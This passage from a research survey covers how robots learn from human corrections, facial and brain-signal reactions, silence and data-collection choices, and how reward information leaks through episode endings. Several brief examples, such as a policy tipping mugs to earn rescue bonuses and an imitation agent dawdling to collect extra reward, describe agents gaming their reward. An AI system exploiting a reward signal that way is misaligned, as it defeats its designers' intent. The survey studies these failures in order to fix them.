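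Some of the gains needed no corrections. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the team used only unaided attempts, 300 per round shared among four robots, and output rose by 50%. In another test, the policy at first often folded a shirt with its collar face down, and two rounds of 600 unaided attempts brought success to 97%. On the same data, RECAP also did far better than two standard ways of training a policy from advantages. These comparisons support the use of advantage labels, but they don't test the rule that every correction is good, because none of them included a version that labelled corrections like any other action.

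Amin and colleagues are cautious about corrections. They point out that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. In their view, operators fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, and the robot refines the details through its own practice. Labeling every correction as good therefore seems a little odd, though even a rough correction may be the best available example of how to save a falling mug.

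*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with RECAP. The team adapted the method, including the rule about corrections, for a humanoid that restocks bags of crisps. The success rate rose from 32% to 42% after one round, then fell to 22% after a second. With 50 attempts at each stage, the rise could easily be due to chance. The team suspects that the robot's own attempts, most of them failures, came to dominate the dataset at the expense of the demonstrations. The refined robots also stopped after one bag, whereas the original policy had managed four in a row. The value function gave a finished placement such a high value that turning back for the next bag counted as a loss. Neither problem is evidence that the corrections in particular were at fault.

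### How good are people's corrections?

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of corrections directly. Eight people with teleoperation experience each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 40,000 steps under human control. The researchers separately trained a strong policy for each task and used its value estimates to score the people's and the robot's actions.

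By this measure, the task took on average 3.16 times as long after a person's corrective action as after the best action available. For ordinary demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than when they began. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. If RECAP's operators were no better, its rule would label at least 30% of corrections positive even though the robot's own choice was at least as good.

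RECAP's operators may well be better than these participants, because they are professionals who work with real robots, while the participants steered with a spacemouse and watched two rendered camera views. The scoring may also be too harsh. The strong policy did each task in a particular way, so a person who grasped an object from the other side could get a poor score for a good plan, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found signs of such differences in approach. Counting wins also gives equal weight to a correction that keeps the mug on the table and one that takes a slightly slow path.

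The quality of corrections affects which algorithm works best. HG-DAgger was competitive with the best methods when the team used simulated supervisors who never failed, but it fell behind as the supervisors got worse. This probably explains why copying worked best for Ai and colleagues, whose simulated corrections came from a motion planner. When four real people supervised two simulated tasks, HG-DAgger learned something but lagged behind Q-OIL, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed.

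### A bonus that must not leak backwards

Q-OIL treats a correction as a suggestion of what to try. While the person is in control, the algorithm adds a small bonus $b$ to the reward, which makes the policy more likely to explore similar actions. If those actions turn out badly, the policy can still learn from the task reward to avoid them. The algorithm also trains the policy to imitate the corrections, but with a low weight.

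The obvious way to add a bonus would backfire. A critic normally learns the value of an action from the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next, so any bonus for being rescued also raises the value of whatever made the rescue necessary. Suppose the arm tips the mug and the operator takes over for 20 steps, with a bonus of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.97. The bonuses are worth

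$$0.1\,(1 + 0.97 + 0.97^2 + \dots + 0.97^{19}) \approx 1.5,$$

which is more than the reward of 1 for putting the mug in the box. A policy trained with this critic could learn to tip mugs in order to get help.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. If $o'$ is the next observation and $a'$ the policy's next action, the critics learn to match these targets:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(o,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(o',a'),$$

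$$Q_{\text{opt}}(o,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(o',a').$$

The bonus $b$ is zero when the robot is in control. The policy learns to choose actions with high $Q_{\text{opt}}$, which encourages it to try what the person did. But both critics use $Q_{\text{task}}$, which never includes a bonus, to value everything that comes later. The rescue that follows therefore adds nothing to the value of tipping the mug.

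Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the design by merging the two critics. The merged version got worse as the bonus grew, while the version with two critics worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. In a simple grid world, the merged critic gave high values to all the squares the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal.

On real robots, the team compared Q-OIL with the same kind of learning without a bonus. Both methods adjusted a pretrained vision-language-action model. A two-armed robot put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts with the bonus and in none without it. The success rates for pouring coffee beans from a test tube were 70% with the bonus and 30% without it, over only ten attempts each. With the bonus, the operator also controlled the robot for less of the training, 18% of the time instead of 25% for the bottle and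 11% instead of 24% for the beans.

### When people step in

Methods that use the timing of a takeover need some idea of why people take over. Korkmaz and Bıyık built theirs, MILE, around an explicit model. The person compares the action $a_h$ she would take with what she expects the robot to do, and steps in with probability

$$\Phi\big(Q(o,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}[Q(o,a)] - c\big).$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is her mental picture of the robot's policy, $c$ is the effort of taking over, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50%. Suppose her own action is worth 9 and $c$ is 3. If she expects the robot's action to be worth 5, she steps in with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. If she expects it to be worth 8, the probability drops to 2%.

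MILE's model of when people take over lets it learn from the steps where nobody intervened, because leaving the robot alone is evidence that its action was good enough. On a real robot arm fitting an octagonal block through a hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts, while methods that copied corrections barely improved. In a study with ten people, the model also predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural classifier.

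Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model accounts only for the current moment, while people may wait to see how things develop. The Q-OIL data supports this. The robot's individual actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. Participants may partly have been following instructions, since the paper says they stepped in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress.

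Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a rule that predicts a takeover when the value of the situation has risen too little over a short stretch of steps. The rule caught 61% of takeovers, compared with 45% for a rule based on single bad actions, but people intervened at only 17.5% of the steps it flagged. If people respond to stalled progress, a penalty on the last few steps before a takeover misses the earlier part of the problem.

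People's timing also depends on what they have come to expect from the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a script. Left alone, it would have succeeded in 75% of its 64 trials for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. The researchers also varied whether the arm took the shortest path, exaggerated its path to make its goal obvious early (legible motion), or headed towards the wrong holes first.

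People corrected a competent robot earlier than a poor one, as long as it moved directly or legibly, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and correct it later. With legible motion, people stepped in when the competent robot still had 16% of its path to go, compared with 4% for the poor one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. If people also become stricter as a single robot improves, they may take over for much smaller faults late in training than early on, yet each takeover may carry the same penalty. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears from the number of trials, since each combination of conditions had only ten people and the analysis treated every correction as independent.

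The paper's accuracy figures are harder to use because they contradict each other. The paper reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's failures but only 2.8% of the competent robot's. The poor robot was due to fail 48 times, so 11.3% is more than five missed failures per person, or at least 8% of the trials that person left uncorrected. The paper gives that share as 4.1%, so the two figures can't both be right. Swapping the two sets of figures would make them consistent but reverse the finding, because people would then have missed 4.1% of the poor robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's. Either way, people missed some failures, so an algorithm can't treat every lack of correction as approval. Legible motion did not make people significantly more accurate.

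Operators also differ in how much of the time they take control. Ai and colleagues had three people with varying teleoperation experience each train a robot to hang a mug, over three rounds of 25 episodes. In the first round, they controlled the robot for 16.1%, 34.6% and 16.4% of the time. Over all three rounds, the shares were 11.8%, 19.9% and 14.7%. If the rounds were about equally long, the shares for the last two rounds were roughly 10%, 13% and 14%, so most of the initial difference had disappeared.

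A falling rate of intervention could mean that the robot is improving or that the operator has become more tolerant. In the team's main experiments, the time under human control per episode fell by 72% over four rounds, and the policies then succeeded at least 90% of the time without help, so those robots had improved. The three-operator study reports no test of its policies without human help. These figures also count only time at the controls. Somebody still had to watch every episode, which limits the labour saved unless one person can supervise several robots.

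## Supervision that people give without meaning to

An operator who spends an hour watching a robot arm handle a mug, without touching the controls, still produces information about the task. She winces when the mug tips, puts it back wherever seems sensible between attempts, and at the end of the day deletes the recordings of attempts that went badly. Developers can choose to use all of this as implicit supervision.

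Some unintended supervision consists of people's reactions to the robot, such as facial expressions, gestures, brain signals, and silence when they might have commented. The rest consists of choices people make while running data collection, such as which tasks to set, how to reset the scene, and which episodes to keep. "Unintended" describes the reactions better than the choices, because developers who discard failed episodes do want the policy to learn from the others, though they may not think about what else it learns from the selection.

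### Paying people to care about a taxi

Faces are hard to use as training data because nobody knows what a given expression means. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, addressed this problem by making people want something the researchers could measure. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, received $12 in poker chips and paid $4 a session to lease a simulated taxi. The taxi earned them $6 for each passenger and cost them $1 for each roadblock it hit and $5 for each parked car. The researchers filmed their faces and labelled the film with the money won or lost at each event.

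The researchers made the taxi drive badly by having it switch at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars. Participants knew that the researchers were recording their reactions "for research purposes", but not that a machine would learn from them.

Six of the researchers first tried to rank the three kinds of object by value themselves, watching the film beside a version of the game with the objects disguised. They were scored with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for guessing. Their average was 0.21. The best scored 0.57, and one did worse than guessing. Smiles were common but nearly useless, because people smiled at both gains and losses. Several earlier systems had counted every smile as praise.

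A neural network then learned to predict the payoff from a few seconds of facial and head movement. It received no information about the game, so the researchers could try it on other tasks. On episodes held out of training, it ranked the objects better than chance for the same 17 people. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi used their faces to update its estimate of the rewards as it drove. It earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a set of rewards that leads to the best driving. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because each session was a single episode.

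The last test used a real robot arm. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven short episodes in which the arm sorted objects. They earned $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and lost $1 for anything else. The network, still trained only on faces from the taxi task, scored how positive the viewers looked. Its ranking of eight arm movements, averaged over all viewers, agreed fairly well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034).

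The transfer from a cartoon taxi to a physical arm is striking, but it depends on pooling data from many viewers' faces, and a robot in a kitchen usually has only one or two people to learn from. The viewers also had money at stake and sat in an isolated room with nothing else to watch.

### Faces without the wages

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum trained a video game character by pressing keys for good and bad. Using data from the 498 visitors whose data was usable, a network predicted which key was pressed from two seconds of video around each press. It was right 66% of the time for people who had heard only about the keys, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 70% for people who believed their faces would also train the character, 73% for people competing against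 family or friends, and 78% for people in both situations.

So faces are easier to read when people are performing or excited. Even the 66% overstates how well a robot would do in everyday use, because every clip surrounds a moment when the person had decided to give feedback, and a robot that watches a face all day has to find those moments first.

Some people show little reaction to a robot's mistakes. Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, had 11 people teach a small humanoid the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, and programmed the robot to get part of it wrong. Three people hardly reacted, even to mistakes they later reported. Another frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again, then told the robot it had danced correctly. Participants frowned more than twice as often when the robot was wrong as when it was right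 (0.53 against 0.21 for each limb it demonstrated), but they also smiled more than twice as often (0.15 against 0.07).

*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock et al., 2025) found the same problem on a larger scale. Forty people held 240 conversations with a robot that interrupted, rambled or said irrelevant things. After each exchange, they pressed a button to record whether the robot had made a mistake. Current vision models barely beat chance at predicting these reports from people's faces, and human raters caught only about half of the mistakes. The models could recognise confusion in clips of exaggerated expressions, so the more likely explanation is that people's faces often showed no reaction. The button may have made this worse, since people who can report a mistake have less need to react to it visibly.

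In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people in 39 visits. The arm sometimes forgot the cup or the capsule. People reacted consistently to these errors and often said, unprompted, what had gone wrong. They also reacted to their friends, their phones and passers-by. Laughter accompanied 35% of the errors, but people also laughed at other times in 33% of the visits. A robot could learn a lot from such reactions, but the main difficulty is working out what each one is about.

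One remedy is for the robot to ask the user questions and adjust its thresholds for facial movements according to the answers, as the system in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) does. This makes the supervision partly explicit again, but answering an occasional question is less work than constantly pressing keys. The thresholds may need readjusting, since people's reactions can change as they get to know the robot.

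### Reading the error from the brain

When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, the error-related potential, which electrodes in a cap can pick up. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* turns it into a reward. A network estimates the probability $p$ that a stretch of the recording contains the response, and the robot receives

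$$r = 1 - p,$$

along with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. The network was usually right 70% to 90% of the time.

Late in training, the simulated arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signals, 54% with the detailed hand-written reward, and none with a reward based only on success and collisions. The paper calls the first two results "comparable". Results varied widely between runs, but a gap of 15 percentage points is larger than that word suggests.

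A more basic limitation is that during training the program replayed recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment. They could not have been reacting to the simulated arm, so the program needed some other way to decide when to play back a perceived error. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from an error detector this unreliable, but not that a person watching the arm would have produced error signals at the right moments.

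The weight given to the signal also matters. The heaviest of three weightings produced the best results in that study, and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) found that the benefit for a reaching task depended on the weighting.

### What silence means

Suppose a robot arm sets down a mug and the person watching gives no feedback. Her silence suggests that the arm did well if she normally complains about mistakes and never praises, but that it did badly if she normally praises and never complains. COACH leaves the policy unchanged when nobody comments, so it doesn't use this information.

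Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, made the idea exact. Let $\mu_+$ be the probability that a trainer stays silent after an action she thinks is right, $\mu_-$ the probability that she stays silent after one she thinks is wrong, and $\epsilon$ the probability that she misjudges the action. Then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\epsilon)\mu_+ + \epsilon\mu_-,$$

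$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \epsilon\mu_+ + (1-\epsilon)\mu_-.$$

Take a trainer who mostly punishes, with $\mu_+ = 0.9$, $\mu_- = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$. She is silent after a right action with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and after a wrong one with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

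$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.86}{0.5 \times 0.86 + 0.5 \times 0.14} = 0.86.$$

For a trainer who mostly rewards, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ swap places and the answer is 0.14. If the robot assigns the two types equal probability, the results average to 0.5 and a single silence gives it no information about the action. It first has to learn the trainer's habits from how she responds to actions it already knows are right or wrong.

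An algorithm that assumes the wrong type of trainer can fail to learn. Loftin and colleagues tested theirs in a grid world with a simulated punisher. When the algorithm was given the trainer's type, it found the intended behaviour in about 51 steps, with only 11 explicit comments. It took 76 steps when it had to infer the type and 191 when it ignored silence. When it treated the punisher as a rewarder, it failed in most runs because it counted every silent approval as a complaint.

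Trainers who mostly punish seem to be rare. Volunteers completed 227 sessions training a virtual dog. They mostly rewarded in 125, commented on both right and wrong actions in 93, mostly punished in six, and seldom said anything in three. The researchers had recruited some volunteers from dog-training groups, which favour rewards, and online workers in later studies mostly commented on both right and wrong actions. Still, a robot designed to treat silence as approval would probably be wrong about many trainers, whose silence means disapproval. In a comparison with real people, the version of the learning program that inferred the trainer's type learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, against 23% for the version that ignored silence.

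The model works only if someone is watching. A trainer who has left the room is silent after both right and wrong actions, and a supervisor who is looking at her phone may fail to take over when she should, so their silence doesn't indicate whether an action was right.

### Treating behaviour as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one formula for all these signals. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that she usually, though not always, picks one that serves the reward she has in mind. If she picks option $c$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$, then

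$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

The function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, $r$ gives the total reward of that behaviour, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she chooses well. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and at very high values she always picks the best option. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from her choice.

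Suppose the arm is carrying a full mug over a laptop and the person presses the stop button. Pressing it leaves the arm where it is, while doing nothing lets it carry on. Say stopping is worth 0 to her, and carrying on is worth 1 if she doesn't mind mugs over laptops and −2 if she does. With $\beta = 1$, she would press the button with probability $1/(1+e) = 0.27$ if she doesn't mind and $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$ if she does. A robot that started at even odds should now be 77% sure that she minds. If she had done nothing, the same calculation would have made the robot 86% sure that she didn't.

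The formula is useful because it treats demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and a press of the stop button as evidence about the same reward, so the robot can multiply their probabilities together. But it can mislead the robot when $\mathcal{C}$ includes options the person didn't have. If she couldn't reach the button, doing nothing was her only option and provides no evidence about laptops. A robot that believes she could have pressed it still arrives at 86%, and will carry the next mug over the laptop with more confidence.

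Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that risk, and Freedman, Shah and Dragan examine it in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

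In their simulated grid worlds, the robot's wrong assumptions about the person's options often did no damage, with a median loss of zero for every type of error. The worst cases came when the robot wrongly assumed that the best option was available to the person and also didn't know about some of the options she did have. In the extreme, the robot takes the person's choice for the worst one available and learns the opposite of what she wants. The people in these experiments were simulated and the grids were tiny, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it would in a home.

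The same doubt applies to a promising use of people's choices at the University of Southern California. Twenty-five people designed signals for a small robot that finds lost objects, using software that showed many pictures, sounds and movements at once. They tried some on the robot and ignored others. The researchers trained a network to tell the explored options from the ignored ones, and it then learned the preferences of 40 new people with 80% less data than standard methods needed. Browsing took no extra effort, and the users described it as fun. But as with the cheap peanuts, a person might have liked an ignored option if she had noticed it.

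### Lessons from the delete key

The choices people make while collecting data affect the robot even if no algorithm tries to interpret them. Suppose operators record 200 attempts at the mug task. In 100 they place the mug in the box and succeed 95 times, and in the other 100 they toss it and succeed 60 times. If someone then deletes every failure, a policy cloned from the remaining recordings will toss the mug in 39% of its attempts instead of 50%. If the policy reproduces that mixture, succeeds as often as the operators did with each method, and is trained again on its own successes, the share of tosses falls to 29%.

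Deleting the tossing episodes marked placing as better than tossing, even though nobody had labelled it that way. Discarding an episode has the same effect on the cloning loss as keeping it with a weight of zero, so keeping only successes works like a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

This lesson is a good one, but deleting the failures also teaches a bad one. Every toss left in the dataset lands in the box, so a network that learns from these recordings to predict success will predict that tossing always works, even though 40 mugs missed. The selection also depends on luck and difficulty. If mugs at the far edge of the table cause most of the failures, deleting failures removes most of the far mugs, and the policy gets the least practice on the hardest cases.

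Researchers filter their data in similar ways. Cui and colleagues dropped any arm episode that departed from the plan, for example because the gripper failed to grasp an object. This made the episodes comparable, but their test can't show how the network would score people's facial reactions to such failures. Developers can avoid much of this problem by keeping and labeling failures, and by recording the rule for what they leave out of training.

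### A tidy table

Resets can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the operator always returns the mug to the same spot with its handle towards the arm, because that makes the next attempt easy. A policy can then learn to ignore the camera and reach for that spot. It will match her actions almost perfectly, but it will miss the mug when someone puts it elsewhere.

An algorithm that infers people's preferences from a scene could make a different mistake. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is untrodden, people have presumably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. A robot that applied the same reasoning to the mug would infer that people like handles to point at robots. That inference would be wrong because the operator was setting up an exercise, whereas the people who avoided the carpet were living there and walking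 where they wanted.

The choice of tasks can have the same effect as a tidy reset. If every episode with a mug on the table comes with the instruction "put the mug in the box", the policy can learn to box every mug regardless of the instruction. The instruction carries information only if somebody also asks for a different task from the same starting scene, such as putting the mug on the shelf. For resets, a program can pick the mug's position at random and tell the operator where to put it, so that her habits don't determine the position.

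### Consent to a reaction

People choose whether to give a demonstration, but reactions such as wincing are mostly involuntary, so Stiber and colleagues let people choose whether to be recorded. They taped a line on the floor around the coffee robot and put up signs explaining that anyone who stepped over it would be recorded. Customers also had to consent on a touch screen before ordering. The camera that detected people approaching stored no video, and the researchers left out the speech of passers-by. This works in a hallway, where people can walk round the tape, but not in a house with a robot in the kitchen, where visitors have no such choice.

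Telling people more also changes the data. The museum visitors who believed their faces mattered moved them more, which is presumably why Cui and colleagues were vague about their purpose and Hayes and colleagues advertised a different one. Both teams obtained consent to take part and explained their purpose afterwards. That is defensible for a short experiment, but it's a poor model for a product that keeps learning for years. In that case, it is more honest to tell people at the start and accept somewhat more exaggerated expressions.

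Brain signals make the problem worse, because an error-related potential is harder to suppress than a facial expression. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could use a system like theirs to record reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, infer what people believe, and make the messages more persuasive. Agreeing to let a robot learn how to carry a mug shouldn't count as agreeing to these uses, even if the camera and recordings are the same.

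## Information about the reward that reaches the robot by accident

Reward leakage happens when information about the reward reaches the robot through a channel nobody chose. In the established sense of the term, that channel is the length of an episode. For example, if a robot is practicing putting a mug in a box and the episode stops early only when the mug is in the box, a short episode means success. Training a robot on people's winces is different, because the developers have chosen that signal and have some idea what it means.

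Dsouza points to two places where standard training software reveals how an episode ended. One is the flag that marks its end. The other is the extra information stored with each step, which can include whether the episode timed out and, in some simulated robot tasks, whether the robot reached its goal.

### Twenty steps against a hundred

Suppose the time limit is 100 steps and the arm can put the mug in a box in 20. The developers want to see what an algorithm learns with no information about the task, so they give it the same reward at every step, whatever happens. The table gives the total reward for each kind of episode.

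| Reward at every step | Mug boxed at step 20, episode ends | Mug never boxed | Mug boxed at step 20, episode runs to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −20 | −100 | −100 |
| +1 | +20 | +100 | +100 |

With a reward of −1 per step, an algorithm that maximises the total learns to put the mug in the box, because success ends the episode early. It first has to succeed by luck, since every episode until then scores −100, but it can then learn from the higher total of the shorter episode. With +1 per step, the arm learns to keep the mug out of the box. If every episode lasts 100 steps, the totals are all equal and the arm learns neither behaviour.

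Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, noticed that the end of an episode can reveal information about the reward in video games. In Breakout, a reward of +1 for every step the player stays alive is enough to get a high score. To test agents driven only by curiosity, they removed the end-of-episode signal. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which was already predictable and so gave little curiosity reward.

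*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that scores in Breakout rose much faster when the software treated each lost life as the end of an episode. It also warns that real robots may have no such signal. In practice, a person watching the robot often provides one by stopping the attempt.

### A reward with a built-in sign

The best-studied case of leakage is adversarial imitation learning. These methods train a network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $D(o,a)$ that a step came from the expert's demonstrations and not from the policy. The policy then earns more reward the more its steps look like the expert's. GAIL, the best-known of these methods, and its variants often use one of two formulas:

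$$r = -\log(1-D) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = \log D.$$

Since $D$ lies between 0 and 1, the first formula is always positive and the second always negative. At $D = 0.5$, the reward per step is +0.69 under the first and −0.69 under the second. The discriminator is supposed to supply all the information about the task, but a positive sign alone favours long episodes and a negative sign favours short ones.

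Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show with a tiny example that this can defeat even a perfect discriminator. In mug terms, the expert lifts the mug and boxes it, which ends the episode. The policy lifts the mug, sets it down, lifts it again and then boxes it. Lifting makes up half of the steps in both cases, so $D$ is 1/2 and each lift earns 0.69. Boxing makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the policy's, so $D$ is 2/3 and the step earns 1.10. The expert never sets the mug down, so that step earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are

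$$\text{expert: } 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78,$$

$$\text{policy: } 0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44.$$

The policy collects more reward than the expert by taking longer than necessary, much as a robot that adds up human praise can collect more of it by walking back and forth.

In other tasks the bias helps. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it using the positive formula with an untrained discriminator that returned 0.5 for every step. Hopper reached about a third of the expert's score, although the algorithm used no demonstrations. It also outscored behaviour cloning, but behaviour cloning was at a disadvantage because the team had kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations to make imitation harder.

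The same formula failed completely when the aim was to finish quickly. People in VR headsets had demonstrated two tasks for a simulated Kuka arm: touching a particular block, and pushing one block up against another. The arm didn't learn, even with 600 of these demonstrations. Once the team corrected the way the algorithm handled endings, the arm learned quickly from human demonstrations, even though the demonstrators' movements were noisy and not always efficient.

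A reward formula that can be positive or negative also has this problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the untrained policy, so most rewards are negative, and the agent may learn to end episodes before it learns to imitate.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found the bias in a much larger study of more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of their ten tasks, longer episodes went with better behaviour. The positive formula did much better than the others on those five, but its advantage disappeared once the team corrected for endings. They conclude that the sign of the reward, more than imitation of the expert, had caused much of the learning.

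### Mazes without demonstrations, and a problem with lava

Dsouza tested how much an agent could learn from the leaked information alone. Dsouza started with a version of GAIL that learns from camera images without the expert's actions, then deleted the part of the discriminator's training that used the demonstrations, so the discriminator gave every image the same negative reward. The agent still learned to solve several simple mazes, some of them in 3D, while the complete method failed. Dsouza suspects that trying to match the expert interfered with learning the simpler lesson that short episodes are good.

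Each task had only three training runs. In theory, any constant negative reward should work, but several fixed values that Dsouza tried did not. In the successful runs, the reward was the same for every image but changed during training. Dsouza suggests that insufficient tuning or the choice of discount factor might explain the difference.

The trick also failed in a maze with a strip of lava, where the episode ends when the agent either steps into the lava or reaches the goal. If the lava is three steps away and the goal is 20, a reward of −1 per step adds up to −3 for the lava and −20 for the goal, so the agent should head for the lava. At +1 per step, it should avoid both. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) likewise reports that, with ordinary GAIL, negative rewards worked well in mazes where only success ended the episode, but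 led to shorter episodes and fewer successes in mazes with several kinds of ending.

Designers can solve the lava problem explicitly by assigning different rewards to different endings, as RECAP does with its large penalty for failure. The ending then affects the total reward by design.

### Two repairs and what they cost

Kostrikov and colleagues' repair gives the time after the ending a reward as well. When an episode ends, the software moves the agent into an absorbing state, an imaginary state that it can never leave, and the discriminator learns a reward $r_{\text{abs}}$ for being there. The total from the last step onwards becomes

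$$R_T = r(o_T,a_T) + \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{\text{abs}} = r(o_T,a_T) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\text{abs}}.$$

Many programs set the absorbing state's reward, $r_{\text{abs}}$, to zero without their users noticing. If every step before it gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, ending the episode then raises the agent's return by 99 points. The agent gains nothing by ending the episode if the absorbing state also gives −1 per step. The discriminator can learn which value is appropriate because the expert's recordings also include the absorbing state.

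The repair requires an extra input that marks the absorbing state, which Dsouza notes may be hard to add when the observations are images. Kostrikov and colleagues also found that computing the infinite sum directly made training much less stable, so they had the algorithm estimate it step by step. More fundamentally, the ending remains visible. According to the documentation of the imitation library, the repair makes comparisons fairer by letting all algorithms exploit the leak equally well, but it doesn't remove the information.

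Fixed-length episodes remove this accidental information. Christiano and colleagues used them so that human feedback would be the agent's only guidance about the task. But if the mug arm succeeds at step 20 and has to continue to step 100, the last 80 steps are wasted. At ten steps a second, that is eight seconds per success, or more than two hours over 1,000 successes. It is also unclear what the arm should do in those eight seconds, since it may have no action that means "stay finished".

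Despite this drawback, the imitation library by default doesn't allow training GAIL, or a reward model based on human preferences, on episodes of varying length. It allows behaviour cloning and DAgger because they learn from single steps and can't exploit the length of an episode. Its documentation accepts exceptions when the ending is trivial and the task is hard. For example, knowing that an episode ends when a robot falls over is little help in solving a Rubik's cube.

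### When a person supplies the ending

In all these cases, a program ends the episode. Applying the term "reward leakage" to signals from people extends its established use, but the mechanism can be the same. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Tests showed that he was responding to slight changes in the questioner's face and posture as he reached the right number. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he couldn't answer when he couldn't see the person's face. The questioners didn't know they were signalling to him when to stop.

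An operator who presses "done" gives a robot similar information. In two of the tasks that Orsini and colleagues studied, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, the human demonstrators decided when they were finished, while each of the agent's episodes lasted exactly 200 steps. The discriminator worked better without the actions when the demonstrations came from people, but usually worked better with the actions when the demonstrations came from a trained agent. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the difference in episode length was responsible, because the agent may have had to make the same movement at a different speed. They did not test this separately from other differences between people and programs.

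The best evidence on stopping rules comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains on stored recordings without new practice. These algorithms can't try actions that are missing from the recordings, so most of them are pessimistic and assume those actions would turn out badly. If operators stop recording whenever an attempt goes wrong, bad actions lead to points where the data runs out, and a pessimistic algorithm learns to avoid those actions even if the recorded rewards are nonsense.

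In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On Hopper recordings in which attempts stopped when the robot fell, the most pessimistic algorithms generally still learned good policies, and in a few cases better ones than with the true reward. On recordings of HalfCheetah, a running robot whose attempts all last 1,000 steps, the false rewards mostly led to policies no better than the behaviour in the data.

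They also tried 15 simulated tasks for a robot arm, in which successful recordings ended with a signal and failures ran until a time limit. With false rewards, the same algorithms generally did at least as well as behaviour cloning. The result shows that a stopping rule can carry information about the reward, but programs produced all of these robot-arm recordings, so it doesn't show how consistently people apply such a rule.

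Some developers already take precautions against this. *Robometer* notes that operators sometimes keep recording for several frames after a task is complete, so it inspects ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended. It also cuts the clips to a fixed number of frames so that the model can't judge quality by length.

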